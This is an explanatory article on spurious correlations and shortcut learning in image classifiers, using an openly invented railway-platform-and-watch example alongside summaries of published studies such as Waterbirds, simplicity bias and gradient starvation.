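# Spurious correlations in image classifiers: why a network can miss a railway platform when a familiar watch is absent

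## The railway platform, the watch and the training set

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into a fixed set of classes, such as "railway platform" and "everything else". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which derive their own rules from a large number of example photographs rather than from a written description of each class. Sometimes an object, background or mark that has nothing to do with the task happens to appear mostly with one class in the examples. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, and a classifier that depends on one is reliable only while the coincidence holds. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), a paper on classifiers with several such faults at once, cites cases in general photo collections, face photographs and COVID-19 chest X-rays.

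A hypothetical classifier built only to recognise railway platforms is right on 95% of its test photographs, and its developers release it. A user then gives it a picture of an ordinary platform, with tracks, a raised edge, a bench and a sign bearing the station's name. The classifier labels it "not a platform". The picture is sharp and the platform fills the frame, but there is no watch in it. Nearly all the training photographs of platforms also showed a watch of one particular type, and the network learned a rule that depends on it.

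The example is an illustration with invented numbers. Searches in English, German, French, Italian and Russian found no published report of such a case with a model, data and results. German *Uhr* and Italian *orologio* mean both clock and watch, so a story about station clocks could have become one about watches in translation, but the searches found no such original either. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), uses a similar illustration in which a classifier meant to recognise cars may rely on the highway in the background instead. Unlike the platform example, the much-repeated story of an army network and its photographs of tanks is told as something that happened.

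### How the classifier gets its rule

Training starts with photographs that people have labelled, here with "platform" or "other". The network receives each photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. It passes them through layers of arithmetic controlled by adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. The network then produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. HUB Scuola's *classificazione delle immagini con intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian school text, gives the example of a picture that scores 70% for cat and 30% for dog.

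At the start of training, the weights produce poor scores. The loss function assigns a number to each answer, which is higher when the answer is wrong or uncertain. One common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the score for the correct class. If a platform photograph gets 30% for "platform", the loss is about 1.20; at 70% it is 0.36, and at 99% it is 0.01. Backpropagation then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and the training program shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times, until the loss stops falling or the developers stop the run.

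This is ordinary training. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define as the search for the weights that make the average loss over the training data as small as possible. For *n* photographs, that means minimising

(1/*n*) × (loss on photograph 1 + loss on photograph 2 + … + loss on photograph *n*).

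This sum uses only pixels and labels. The developers know that "platform" means a raised surface where passengers board trains, but the training program uses the word only as the name of one of two classes. The formula doesn't include the intended concept, which is what the people who set the task want the classifier to recognise. Mucsányi and colleagues likewise write that tasks are "not inherent to the data" and that humans always define them.

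### Two thousand photographs

The training set in the example has 1,000 photographs of railway platforms and 1,000 of other things, such as streets, kitchens and beaches. The watch appears in 950 of the platform photographs and 50 of the others.

| | Watch in view | No watch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Other | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

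The simplest rule that could exploit this table is to label an image "platform" if it contains the watch and "other" if it doesn't. This rule is right on the 950 platforms with the watch and the 950 other scenes without it, or 1,900 of 2,000 images (95%). It is wrong on all 50 platforms without the watch and on the 50 kitchens and beaches where someone is wearing the watch.

Suppose a second team wanted a watch detector and labelled the same 2,000 photographs "watch" and "no watch". Their labels would match the first team's on 1,900 of them, with "watch" in place of "platform". Only the other 100 photographs, 5% of the set, distinguish learning to find platforms from learning to find watches. The table shows how little evidence there is against relying on the watch, but it doesn't explain why training so often ends up with that rule when both are available.

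A *core feature* is a visible property that belongs to the intended concept, such as the raised edge beside the track for a platform. A *spurious cue*, such as the watch, is a visible property that accompanies a class in the training data without belonging to the intended concept. The terms "core" and "spurious" are common in the field, and Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) build their theory on them in *Complexity Matters*. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) uses "spurious feature" more narrowly, for something that accompanies the class object and that the classifier has also picked up. It is clearer to separate the cue from a network's use of it. The watch is a spurious cue because it appears with platforms in the training photographs, whether or not any network uses it, and how far a given network depends on it must be measured separately.

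The rule "watch means platform" is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that works on data like the training data and fails when the spurious cue no longer accompanies the class. Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term and summarised their account for general readers in *Shortcuts* (The Gradient, 2020).

Each of the four inner cells of the table is a *group*, the set of images that share one combination of class and cue. Sagawa and colleagues define groups the same way, with one for each pairing of a label with a value of the suspect attribute (here, whether the cue is present). *Average accuracy* is the share of all test images that the classifier gets right. *Worst-group accuracy* is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. If the test images are split among the groups in the same proportions as in the table, the watch rule has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy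 of zero.

Both figures can be true of one classifier because the average weights each group by its size. With *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for the accuracies on the four groups, in the order platform with watch, platform without, other with watch, other without, the average is

0.475*a* + 0.025*b* + 0.025*c* + 0.475*d*.

Platforms without the watch have a weight of 2.5% in the average accuracy, so a classifier that went from missing all of them to recognising all of them would raise that average by 2.5 percentage points.

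The two classes in the table are deliberately the same size. If 90% of the photographs showed platforms, a network could do well by answering "platform" in unclear cases, and the resulting errors would mix with those caused by the watch. The closest published parallel, the UrbanCars data set from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, has the same design. Classifiers must tell car body types apart in images with two planted spurious cues, the background and an accompanying object. According to the paper's appendix, each class has 4,000 training images, and only the cues are out of balance.

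### What a random test set leaves out

Developers test a classifier on photographs they set aside before training, because a large network can memorise the ones it trained on. They usually choose the test photographs at random, which works well for detecting a network that has memorised its examples without learning a rule that applies to new ones.

The watch rule also works on new photographs, provided they come from the same collection. Suppose the developers gathered 2,400 photographs in the proportions of the table and randomly chose 400 for testing, leaving the 2,000 for training. The test set would contain roughly 190 platforms with the watch, 10 platforms without it, 10 other scenes with it and 190 other scenes without it. In about 19 out of 20 such draws, the watch rule would score between 93% and 97%. Repeating the draw would give much the same result, because random selection roughly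 preserves the collection's proportions, including how often the watch appears in platform photographs and in other scenes.

Developers who rely on the test score can even choose the worse classifier. Suppose a second network ignores the watch, uses the raised edge and the track, and gets 93% right in every group. It will score about 372 on the 400 test photographs, against about 380 for the watch rule, so a team that picks the higher score will release the watch rule. But on 1,000 new photographs of platforms with no watch in view, the second network would recognise about 930 platforms and the released classifier none.

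Distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and those it is used on, and a mild shift is enough to make the watch rule fail. Suppose that in everyday use the two classes are equally common and the watch is no more likely to appear on a platform than anywhere else. If it appears in a share *q* of all photographs, the rule is right on a share *q* of the platforms and 1 − *q* of the other scenes. The average is one half whatever *q* is, so the classifier that scored 95% is now no more accurate than a coin toss.

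Real networks rarely follow the one-line rule alone. Sagawa and colleagues measured the effect of ordinary training on Waterbirds, a data set with the same structure, which they made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The design is now a standard teaching example, and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) models its running example on it. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. ResNet-50, a widely used network, reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on test images but only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. The network had learned something about birds, because otherwise it would have scored even lower on that group, but the background could still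 lead it to the wrong answer.

In the same experiment, checking the training results would not have revealed the fault. The network classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, including those 56 images. It had enough weights to fit the exceptions one by one, but doing so did not give it a rule that worked on new exceptions. Likewise, in the platform example, a large network might classify all 50 watchless platforms in the training set correctly and still miss most new ones.

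Having too few exceptions was not the only problem. Sagawa and colleagues also trained the network to tell blond hair from dark on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 images. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%. The smallest group had about 25 times as many images as the one in Waterbirds, yet the result was no better. However, it made up a smaller share of its training set, under 1%, and the two tasks differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

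Developers who already suspect the watch can report the test score separately for each group. On the 400 photographs above, this would immediately expose a network that relies only on the watch, because it would miss about ten out of ten platforms without the watch. A network that relies on the watch only in part would be harder to detect. If it recognised seven of the ten, its true rate could lie anywhere from about 35% to 93%, because the sample is so small. Estimating a rate near 70% to within five percentage points either way takes some 320 photographs of platforms without the watch, more than six times as many as the training set contains.

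## What makes a correlation spurious

Whether the watch is a spurious cue depends on what the developers meant by "platform". The watch appears with platforms in their photographs but is not part of a platform. Statisticians define spuriousness without considering anyone's intentions, and machine-learning researchers have added several other definitions. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes the field as still lacking a unified, formal definition of the features that shortcuts exploit.

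Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed 287 papers on why researchers object to correlations they call spurious. The most common reason, given in 126 papers (44%), was that the correlation would not hold on new data. Other reasons were that the cue was irrelevant to the task (104 papers, 36%), that using it could cause social or ethical harm (80, 28%), and that a person would not use it (53, 18%). Only 12 papers (4%) cited causation, which is central to the statistical definition. A paper could count towards several reasons, and many stated theirs so loosely that classifying them took some judgement, but the gap between causation and the other reasons is too wide for that to matter much.

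### Competing definitions applied to the watch

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from coincidence or from a confounder, a third variable that affects the other two. Coincidence can't explain the watch's correlation with platforms. If the two were unrelated, the watch's 1,000 appearances would split into about 500 per class, give or take a few dozen, but the actual split is 950 to 50. A confounder could explain it. Perhaps one railway employee, who wears the company's watch and whose wrist keeps getting into the picture, took most of the platform photographs. The photographer then affects both what the picture shows and whether the watch is in it, so the correlation is spurious by this definition.

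The statistical definition also covers correlations worth using. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The correlation between them is spurious because the phase of the moon drives both, but it is stable, so a model could predict tides fairly well from moonlight.

The causal definition is close to the statistical one but uses interventions to test for causation. Removing the watch does not change the platform, and moving the wearer to a beach does not remove the watch, so neither causes the other and the correlation is spurious. The correlation between platforms and suitcases is genuine, because platforms attract travellers, who bring suitcases. But a classifier that needs to see a suitcase will still miss every empty platform. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* likewise warns that dealing with confounders does not remove every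 shortcut, because a clue from further along a causal chain can fail once someone intervenes in the chain.

*Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of how to locate concepts inside networks, uses a stricter test, which counts a feature as spurious if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. The suitcase is spurious by this test, and the raised edge might be too, because some stations have platforms almost level with the rails.

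In Bell and Wang's survey, the most common reason for calling a correlation spurious is a practical one, that it breaks down when the classifier is in use. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), on software that chooses between algorithms, formalizes this by dividing the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but it carries none when the software is in use.

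Suppose the raised edge is visible in 900 of the 1,000 platform photographs, hidden by crowds in the other 100, and absent from all 1,000 photographs of other scenes. Platforms then make up 9% of the 1,100 photographs without a visible edge. If the watch is as common on crowded platforms as on the rest, it appears in 95 of the 100 crowded photographs and 50 of the 1,000 other scenes, so platforms make up 66% of the photographs with the watch but no visible edge (95 of 145). In everyday use, where the watch is equally common everywhere, platforms would make up 9% of the photographs without a visible edge, whether or not the watch was present. The watch is therefore spurious under this definition too. But if every platform photograph showed the edge, the edge alone would determine the label and the watch would add no information. The definition would then no longer apply to the watch, although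 a network could still rely on it.

A practical definition also requires predicting the conditions in which the classifier will be used. If the railway company uses it only at its own stations, where all staff wear the watch, the correlation holds, and so isn't spurious, until the company changes its uniform. Bell and Wang object that researchers who appeal to new data rarely specify which data they mean. Without that detail, every correlation would be spurious, because none holds under every conceivable change.

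In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) formally define a spurious correlation in terms of the training set. Each image has a label *y* and an attribute *a* that is "non-predictive" of the label. A spurious correlation, written ⟨*y*, *a*⟩, is an association between the two where the attribute also occurs with other labels. The watch does occur with other labels, since it appears with 950 platforms and 50 other scenes. But the watch alone predicts 95% of the labels in the training set, so it is "non-predictive" only if the term refers to something beyond that set. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a perfect correlation can also be spurious. If the watch appeared in all 1,000 platform photographs and nowhere else, it would not meet the definition because it would occur with only one label, yet the network would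 be worse off because it would have no exceptions to learn from.

That survey's own definition depends on which input features people intend a classifier to use for a given task. Any correlation between the target and a feature they consider irrelevant is spurious, however strong it is and whatever produced it. This definition correctly classifies the watch, the suitcase and the perfect correlation. The survey then separates correlations that exist in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water, from those that data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds. The watch correlation could be either kind. If railway staff everywhere wear the watch, the correlation will probably persist when the classifier is used, but if it came from one employee's photographs, it will probably vanish.

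This definition requires someone to supply the list of relevant features, because statistics on the training set can't identify them. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, counts an attribute as spuriously correlated with a label if its presence changes the label's probability. The watch meets that criterion because it raises the share of platforms from 50% to 95%, but the raised edge also meets it, even though it is a relevant feature. People must also agree on what the task is. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph of an angler holding a tench, a kind of fish, from ImageNet, a collection widely used to train and compare classifiers. ImageNet has a class for the tench but none for the angler, so only the fish counts as relevant, although the photographer might have considered the angler relevant too.

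*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts using both intention and a practical test. It starts with all possible decision rules, including useless ones such as "platform whenever the picture contains a grey pixel", and narrows them down in stages. Some rules fit the training photographs, sometimes only by memorising them. Fewer also work on new photographs from the same collection, and the watch rule is one of these. Fewer still keep working when the data change in ways that don't affect the intended concept. These are the intended solutions, and the rules that fail only at this last stage are shortcuts.

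Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions varied. Shape, position or the number of white pixels could have separated the original pictures, and nothing in the training data identified shape as the intended feature. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have taken the shortcut of relying on position.

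Intention is the better guide to which cues are spurious, because it doesn't change with the strength of the correlation or where the classifier is used. It is little help in judging how much a spurious cue matters, so developers need the forecast for that.

### Correlation, reliance and harm

A cue can correlate with a class in the data without any classifier relying on it, and a classifier can rely on a cue without doing harm. The terms in the literature blur these distinctions. Besides using "spurious" narrowly, *Spurious Features Everywhere* calls a feature "correlated" if no classifier has learned to use it, and "harmful" if it is enough on its own to produce the prediction. *UNMASK* searches separately for correlations in the data and for the subset that a trained model exploits.

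Correlation, reliance and harm each need their own evidence. Counting photographs establishes that the watch correlates with platforms. Establishing reliance requires changing the watch, leaving the rest of the picture alone and comparing the classifier's scores. Suppose a network scores a photograph at 99% for "platform", and at 90% after an editor removes the watch. The network relies on the watch, but its answer is still right. The odds have fallen from 99:1 to 9:1, a factor of 11. If removing the watch has the same effect on the odds for a murky photograph that scores 60%, the score falls to 12% and the network misses the platform. The harm depends on how many murky photographs the users have and on what they do with the answers.

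A real and stable correlation can also cause harm. In Bell and Wang's example, much online abuse targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups correlate with abuse. A filter that relies on this correlation will flag neutral posts containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian".

### Missing cues and false triggers

Relying on the watch can cause two opposite errors. The classifier may miss a platform because the watch is absent (a *missing-cue* failure) or label a beach "platform" because the watch is present (a *false-trigger* failure). The one-line watch rule makes both errors, but a classifier can easily make just one. Comparing three rules shows this, assuming the raised edge is visible in every platform photograph and in no other.

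| Answer "platform" if the image has | Platform with watch | Platform, no watch | Other with watch | Other, no watch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the watch | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| the edge and the watch | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| the edge or the watch | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 97.5% |

The "edge and watch" rule misses every platform without the watch, but a developer who tests only for false triggers, by showing the classifier watches on beaches and in kitchens, will not find this error. Testing only on watchless platforms would likewise fail to reveal the false triggers that the "edge or watch" rule produces. Published cases include both kinds of error. Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

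*Spurious Features Everywhere* further divides false triggers into two kinds, with examples from ImageNet. In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier assigns a class to images that contain the cue but no object of that class. Bird feeders were visible in about 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds, and parts of feeders in another 15%, and classifiers labelled photographs of feeders without birds "hummingbird". In a *spurious shared feature*, the cue occurs in two classes but more often in one, and the classifier assigns images of the other class to the one where the cue is more common. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more of the training images with jets show fireboats, so a classifier can label a fountain with a jet "fireboat". A single cue can cause both errors, and classifiers also labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird".

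In the platform example, shared features and class extension coincide, because "other" covers everything that isn't a platform. They differ if the classes are "platform", "kitchen" and "beach". A beach with the watch in view that gets the label "platform" is then a case of a shared feature, while a watch on an office desk, which belongs to none of the classes, is a case of class extension. Neither type includes the missing cue. The paper calls a feature harmful only if it can produce the answer alone, so the "edge and watch" rule has no harmful feature by that standard, even though it left a user's ordinary platform unrecognised.

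### When the labels name watches

In a second reading of the story, the classifier is meant to recognise watches but labels railway platforms as watches. The second team from earlier labelled the same 2,000 photographs "watch" and "no watch", so the watch is now the intended concept and the look of a platform is the spurious cue. A rule that answers "watch" whenever it finds a platform fails on the same 100 photographs as the first team's watch rule, but with the errors reversed. It labels platforms without watches "watch" and misses the watches in kitchens and on beaches. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly notes that if people wanted to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the birds' own features would be the source of spurious correlations.

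An image of a platform without the watch distinguishes a platform classifier that depends on the watch from a watch classifier that depends on platforms. The first labels the image "other", and the second labels it "watch".

A classifier's response to a picture of an empty railway platform is harder to interpret if its classes are types of watch. Suppose a catalogue has ten types, and the manufacturer of one photographed nearly all its watches on railway platforms. A classifier with only those ten classes must label every picture as one of them, even a picture of an empty platform, so a watch label alone is not evidence of a shortcut. It would be evidence of a shortcut if the classifier repeatedly labelled different empty platforms as that manufacturer's type, or failed to recognise that type in a kitchen.

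### Rails, keyboards and other useful context

Pictures with rails in them are more likely to contain a train, but rails are not part of a train. *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation* (Kolesnikov and Lampert, 2016) uses this example to show what labels leave out. If every training photograph with the label "train" shows both a train and rails, the labels don't indicate which one the word refers to. A person has to supply that information. In the study, a program grouped similar image regions within each of 1,000 classes, and an annotator marked which groups showed the object itself. In 182 classes, at least one group showed something else. The whole job took less than six hours.

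*Railroad is not a Train* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) measured the confusion on real photographs. It used class activation mapping, a technique that marks the parts of an image that contribute most to a classifier's answer. For every 100 pixels of train it marked correctly, the technique also marked 11 pixels of railway track and 9 of platform as "train". A method designed to cover the whole object instead of its most distinctive parts marked 24 pixels of track and 20 of platform for the same number of train pixels. Here the train is the intended concept and the platform is the accompanying cue. These figures measure where the maps fall, not how often a classifier would report a train on an empty track.

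Whether rails are acceptable evidence of a train depends on how the classifier is used. A classifier that partly relies on rails will probably find more of the trains in a collection of holiday photographs. But rails are no help in detecting approaching trains with a camera at a level crossing, because they are in every picture.

A keyboard can help a classifier recognise a computer monitor without outweighing the monitor's own appearance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dark, blurred rectangle is equally likely to be a monitor or a television, and that a keyboard stands in front of 80% of monitors and 5% of televisions. With a keyboard in view, the chance of a monitor rises from 50% to 94%. Without one it falls to 17%, so the best guess will miss some monitors that have no keyboard. Those misses are reasonable when the rectangle is blurred. But if the picture is sharp enough that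 the screen's appearance alone makes a monitor 1,000 times as likely as a television, the chance of a monitor stays above 99% even without a keyboard. A classifier that still misses the monitor gives the missing keyboard far too much weight.

Geirhos and colleagues report that people react faster to objects in expected surroundings, but that missing context affects people's answers much less than neural networks' answers. Human behavior is still an imperfect standard for judging which correlations are spurious. Bell and Wang point out that visual perception differs between cultures, and that developers of medical software often want it to outperform people.

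Removing context altogether can reduce accuracy. Kolesnikov and Lampert found a few classes where suppressing the accompanying object made localization worse. For bath towels, for instance, a box around the whole person was often close enough to count as correct. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020) tests classifiers on objects with and without their usual companions. Giving extra weight to the rare training images without the companion scored 30.4% on objects alone and 60.8% on objects with their companions. Another simple correction scored 25.2% and 65.9%, about five points lower on objects alone and five points higher on objects with their companions. The paper's own methods are designed to improve accuracy on objects alone without lowering it on objects with their companions, which is a more sensible goal than ignoring context.

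### Leakage, wrong labels and adversarial examples

Data leakage can resemble a spurious correlation. It occurs when training uses information that will not be available when the classifier is in use, or when the same material ends up in both the training and the test set. If the developers took the photographs from videos and split the frames at random, the network could recognise a station it had already seen, and the test score would be too high. Keeping all the frames from each station in the same set would solve that, but it would not stop the network from relying on the watch, which appears at many stations.

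A spurious correlation can exist even when every label is correct. This is true in the platform example, so rechecking all 2,000 labels would not help. Classifiers can also make mistakes because classes overlap, as "notebook" and "laptop" do in ImageNet. *Spurious Features Everywhere* excludes such pairs because a classifier can confuse them without having learned a misleading cue.

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered to make a classifier fail, often by changing many pixels too slightly for people to notice. The watch, by contrast, is an ordinary object in an unaltered photograph, and nobody put it there to deceive the classifier. Backdoor attacks are harder to distinguish from spurious correlations. In these attacks, an attacker adds a mark such as a small coloured patch to some training images and labels them all "horse". The trained network behaves normally on images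 without the patch and answers "horse" when the patch is present. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats the link between patch and label as a spurious correlation that the attacker created on purpose, and suggests that methods for detecting such attacks may also find accidental shortcuts.

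## Why training favours the easier cue

Only 100 of the 2,000 training photographs count against the watch rule, but a rule based on the raised edge could get those right as well. The usual explanation of why training ends up with the watch has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The watch predicts the label in the training photographs.
2. It is easier to learn than the look of a platform.
3. Ordinary training rewards nothing except a lower average loss.
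4. Therefore the network comes to rely on the watch.

The watch meets premise 1 by construction, since it alone gives the right label for 95% of the photographs. Premise 3 follows from the formula for ordinary training, which has no term that rewards using the right evidence. Premise 2 is less secure. The argument is circular if "easier" only means "what networks learn first", so premise 2 needs a separate measure of difficulty.

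If a network can identify every platform by its edge, it can ignore the watch and reach as low an average loss as a network that uses it. Average loss then doesn't explain why training would produce one network rather than the other. The explanation therefore depends on how well core features such as the edge predict the label.

### When the watch is the better evidence

Suppose that crowds, fog and odd camera angles often obscure the scene. In this new set of invented figures, the core features together indicate the right class 80% of the time, and the watch does so 95% of the time. Suppose also that the two are independent within each class, so the watch is no more common on clear platforms than on obscured ones. With 1,000 photographs of each class, the expected counts are as follows.

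| Core features suggest | Watch | Platforms | Other scenes | Chance of a platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| platform | in view | 760 | 10 | 98.7% |
| platform | absent | 40 | 190 | 17.4% |
| other | in view | 190 | 40 | 82.6% |
| other | absent | 10 | 760 | 1.3% |

An image with a clearly visible platform but no watch falls in the second row. The probability that an image in that row shows a platform is 0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95), or about 0.17, so the best answer is "other".

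In every row, the best answer agrees with the watch. The core features multiply the odds by 4 (0.8/0.2) in favour of the class they suggest, and the watch multiplies them by 19 (0.95/0.05). When the two disagree, the odds are 19 to 4 in favour of the class the watch suggests. The more reliable cue always has the larger factor, so if the watch is even slightly more reliable than the core features, the best answer always agrees with the watch, and the core features affect only how confident that answer is.

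On data like the training data, no other rule based on the same evidence makes fewer errors than following the watch. If the scores match the true probabilities, the average loss is about 0.50 with the core features alone, 0.20 with the watch alone and 0.16 with both, so a program that lowers the average loss will use the watch. Following the watch causes extra errors only after a distribution shift. If the watch becomes equally common in both classes, the rule is right half the time, while the core features alone would still be right 80% of the time.

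Several core cues together can outweigh the absence of the watch. Suppose the edge, the track and the station sign are each right 80% of the time and independent of one another. When all three indicate a platform, they multiply the odds by 64, and the estimated probability that a watchless scene is a platform rises to 77%. If one of the three points the other way, the probability drops back to 17%. The network would therefore recognise about half of the watchless platforms. This is closer to the partial reliance seen in real networks than the all-or-nothing result in the table.

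*Gradient Starvation* (2020), a paper on how features compete during training, describes an experiment in which networks had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test images. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test. A network trained on grey copies of the images scored 73.0% in the test. Because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, the result doesn't show that networks favour an easy cue over a more reliable one.

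### When the core features predict perfectly

In many image tasks, the object determines the label, so the best possible rule doesn't use any spurious cue. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives Waterbirds as an example. The bird's body determines the label, yet the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained made mistakes because of the background. The calculation above can't explain those mistakes, so something in the training process must favour the cue.

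One possible explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested it with images made of two stacked halves. One class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough, or nearly enough, to identify the class. GoogLeNet, an image network, reached 95.4% on the vehicles alone. But four networks trained on the stacked images all relied entirely on the digits. Swapping the vehicles at random left their scores essentially unchanged, while swapping the digits reduced the scores to chance.

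Shah and colleagues' second experiment is closer to the watch example, because the simple cue was also the less reliable one. The inputs were lists of numbers instead of pictures. One number separated the classes with a single threshold but was right only 95% of the time. Each of the others was right 100% of the time but needed a more complex rule, because the two classes alternated in seven bands along its range. The networks scored about 95% on new data and did not use the fully reliable numbers. Searching over learning rate, batch size and two other training settings didn't help. Yet the same networks learned the seven-band rule and scored 100% when the simple number was removed.

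These data sets have an advantage over photographs because their designers know exactly which features they contain and how complex each one is. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations were confined to such semi-synthetic images because there was no rigorous definition of a feature, and they supply one for networks with one hidden layer. But a handwritten 0 is far easier to recognise than a photograph of a car, and a watch and a platform may be much closer in difficulty.

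In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found a milder form of the effect in more natural images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on pictures from Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against mismatched backgrounds fell much faster than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. The networks still used the bird but gave the background more weight than its reliability justified.

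### What makes one cue easier than another

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested which cues networks use when all are equally reliable. It trained networks on simple drawings in which colour, size, shape and orientation changed together, so any one of the four was enough to identify the class. The test drawings mixed these properties, so a small blue triangle might belong to one class by size, another by shape and a third by colour. The class the network chose showed which cue it was using.

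All three types of network tested favoured colour, with nearly 100% of their answers on the mixed drawings matching it. In two of the three types, agreement with the other cues was no better than chance. The results varied little over ten runs from different starting weights, and when the researchers excluded colour from the competing cues, the networks favoured size. On photographs of faces, where the candidate cues were ethnicity, gender and age, the networks favoured ethnicity, but less strongly than they had favoured colour in the drawings. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' answers, so the networks were probably also using something the researchers had not labelled.

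Scimeca and colleagues also measured the difficulty of each cue separately, as premise 2 requires. For each cue, they looked for the smallest network of one family that could learn to sort the drawings by that cue alone, with under 1% error on the training set. Colour required a network with about 1,200 adjustable numbers, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. This order largely matches the order in which the networks relied on the cues.

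One explanation is that far more settings of the weights produce a simple rule than a complex one, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one. To check this, researchers took networks that already sorted images by shape, size or orientation, disturbed the weights and trained them again. The larger the disturbance, the more the retrained networks sorted by colour. Networks that started out sorting by colour kept doing so even after large disturbances.

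A cue's size in the picture also affects how much a network relies on it. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a cue's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They made images containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that hinted at the class, and enlarged the circle. When the two were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as it grew. At a size ratio of four to one, the network leaned towards the circle even when the square was more reliable. In the Waterbirds pictures, enlarging the bird, cutting patches out of the background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on birds in the wrong setting.

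An easy cue can be something other than an object, and people may not even notice it. Any image can be broken down into wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies for fine detail. Earlier work found that networks trained to predict quantities learn low frequencies first. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested whether this also holds for classification. They generated four data sets, each with one class confined to a single frequency band, and placed that band lowest in one data set and highest in another. The networks learned the confined class first every time, so the order of learning depended on how clearly a frequency band set a class apart.

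Wang and colleagues then trained networks on ten classes of real photographs and, for each class, filtered the images to keep only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most to the network's classification. A ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of the filtered zebras, compared with 96% of the originals, but it also labelled about 12% of the images from other classes "zebra" after the same filtering. The researchers call such a set of frequencies a *frequency shortcut*. The network also labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with high confidence. Training on images with altered textures weakened the zebra shortcut but created a shape-based one for Siamese cats. After filtering, that network recognised 98% of the cats and mistook 55% of the other images for them.

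Text classifiers behave similarly. A language model trained to separate Spanish code from English prose tends to sort new passages by language rather than by whether they are code or prose. Recent experiments predict which of two properties of a text a classifier will follow by assigning each property a single "feature strength".

By these measures, the watch could be either easy or hard to learn. All watches of one type have the same dial and hands, whereas platforms differ in length, curvature, lighting and viewpoint, so a small network could probably learn the watch sooner. But a watch on someone's wrist fills very little of the picture, which could make it harder to learn. Even very small cues can be learned quickly, though. In *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks reached very high training accuracy within a few passes through the data when a single altered pixel identified the class.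 Premise 2 concerns a particular cue and a particular concept, so developers have to test it for each pair.

### Gradient starvation

Learning the watch first would do little harm if the network then learned the edge just as thoroughly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named a process that can prevent this *gradient starvation*. The gradient is the set of corrections that backpropagation calculates, and with the logarithmic loss these corrections shrink as the answers improve. A platform photograph with a score of *p* for "platform" pushes that score upwards with a strength of 1 − *p*.

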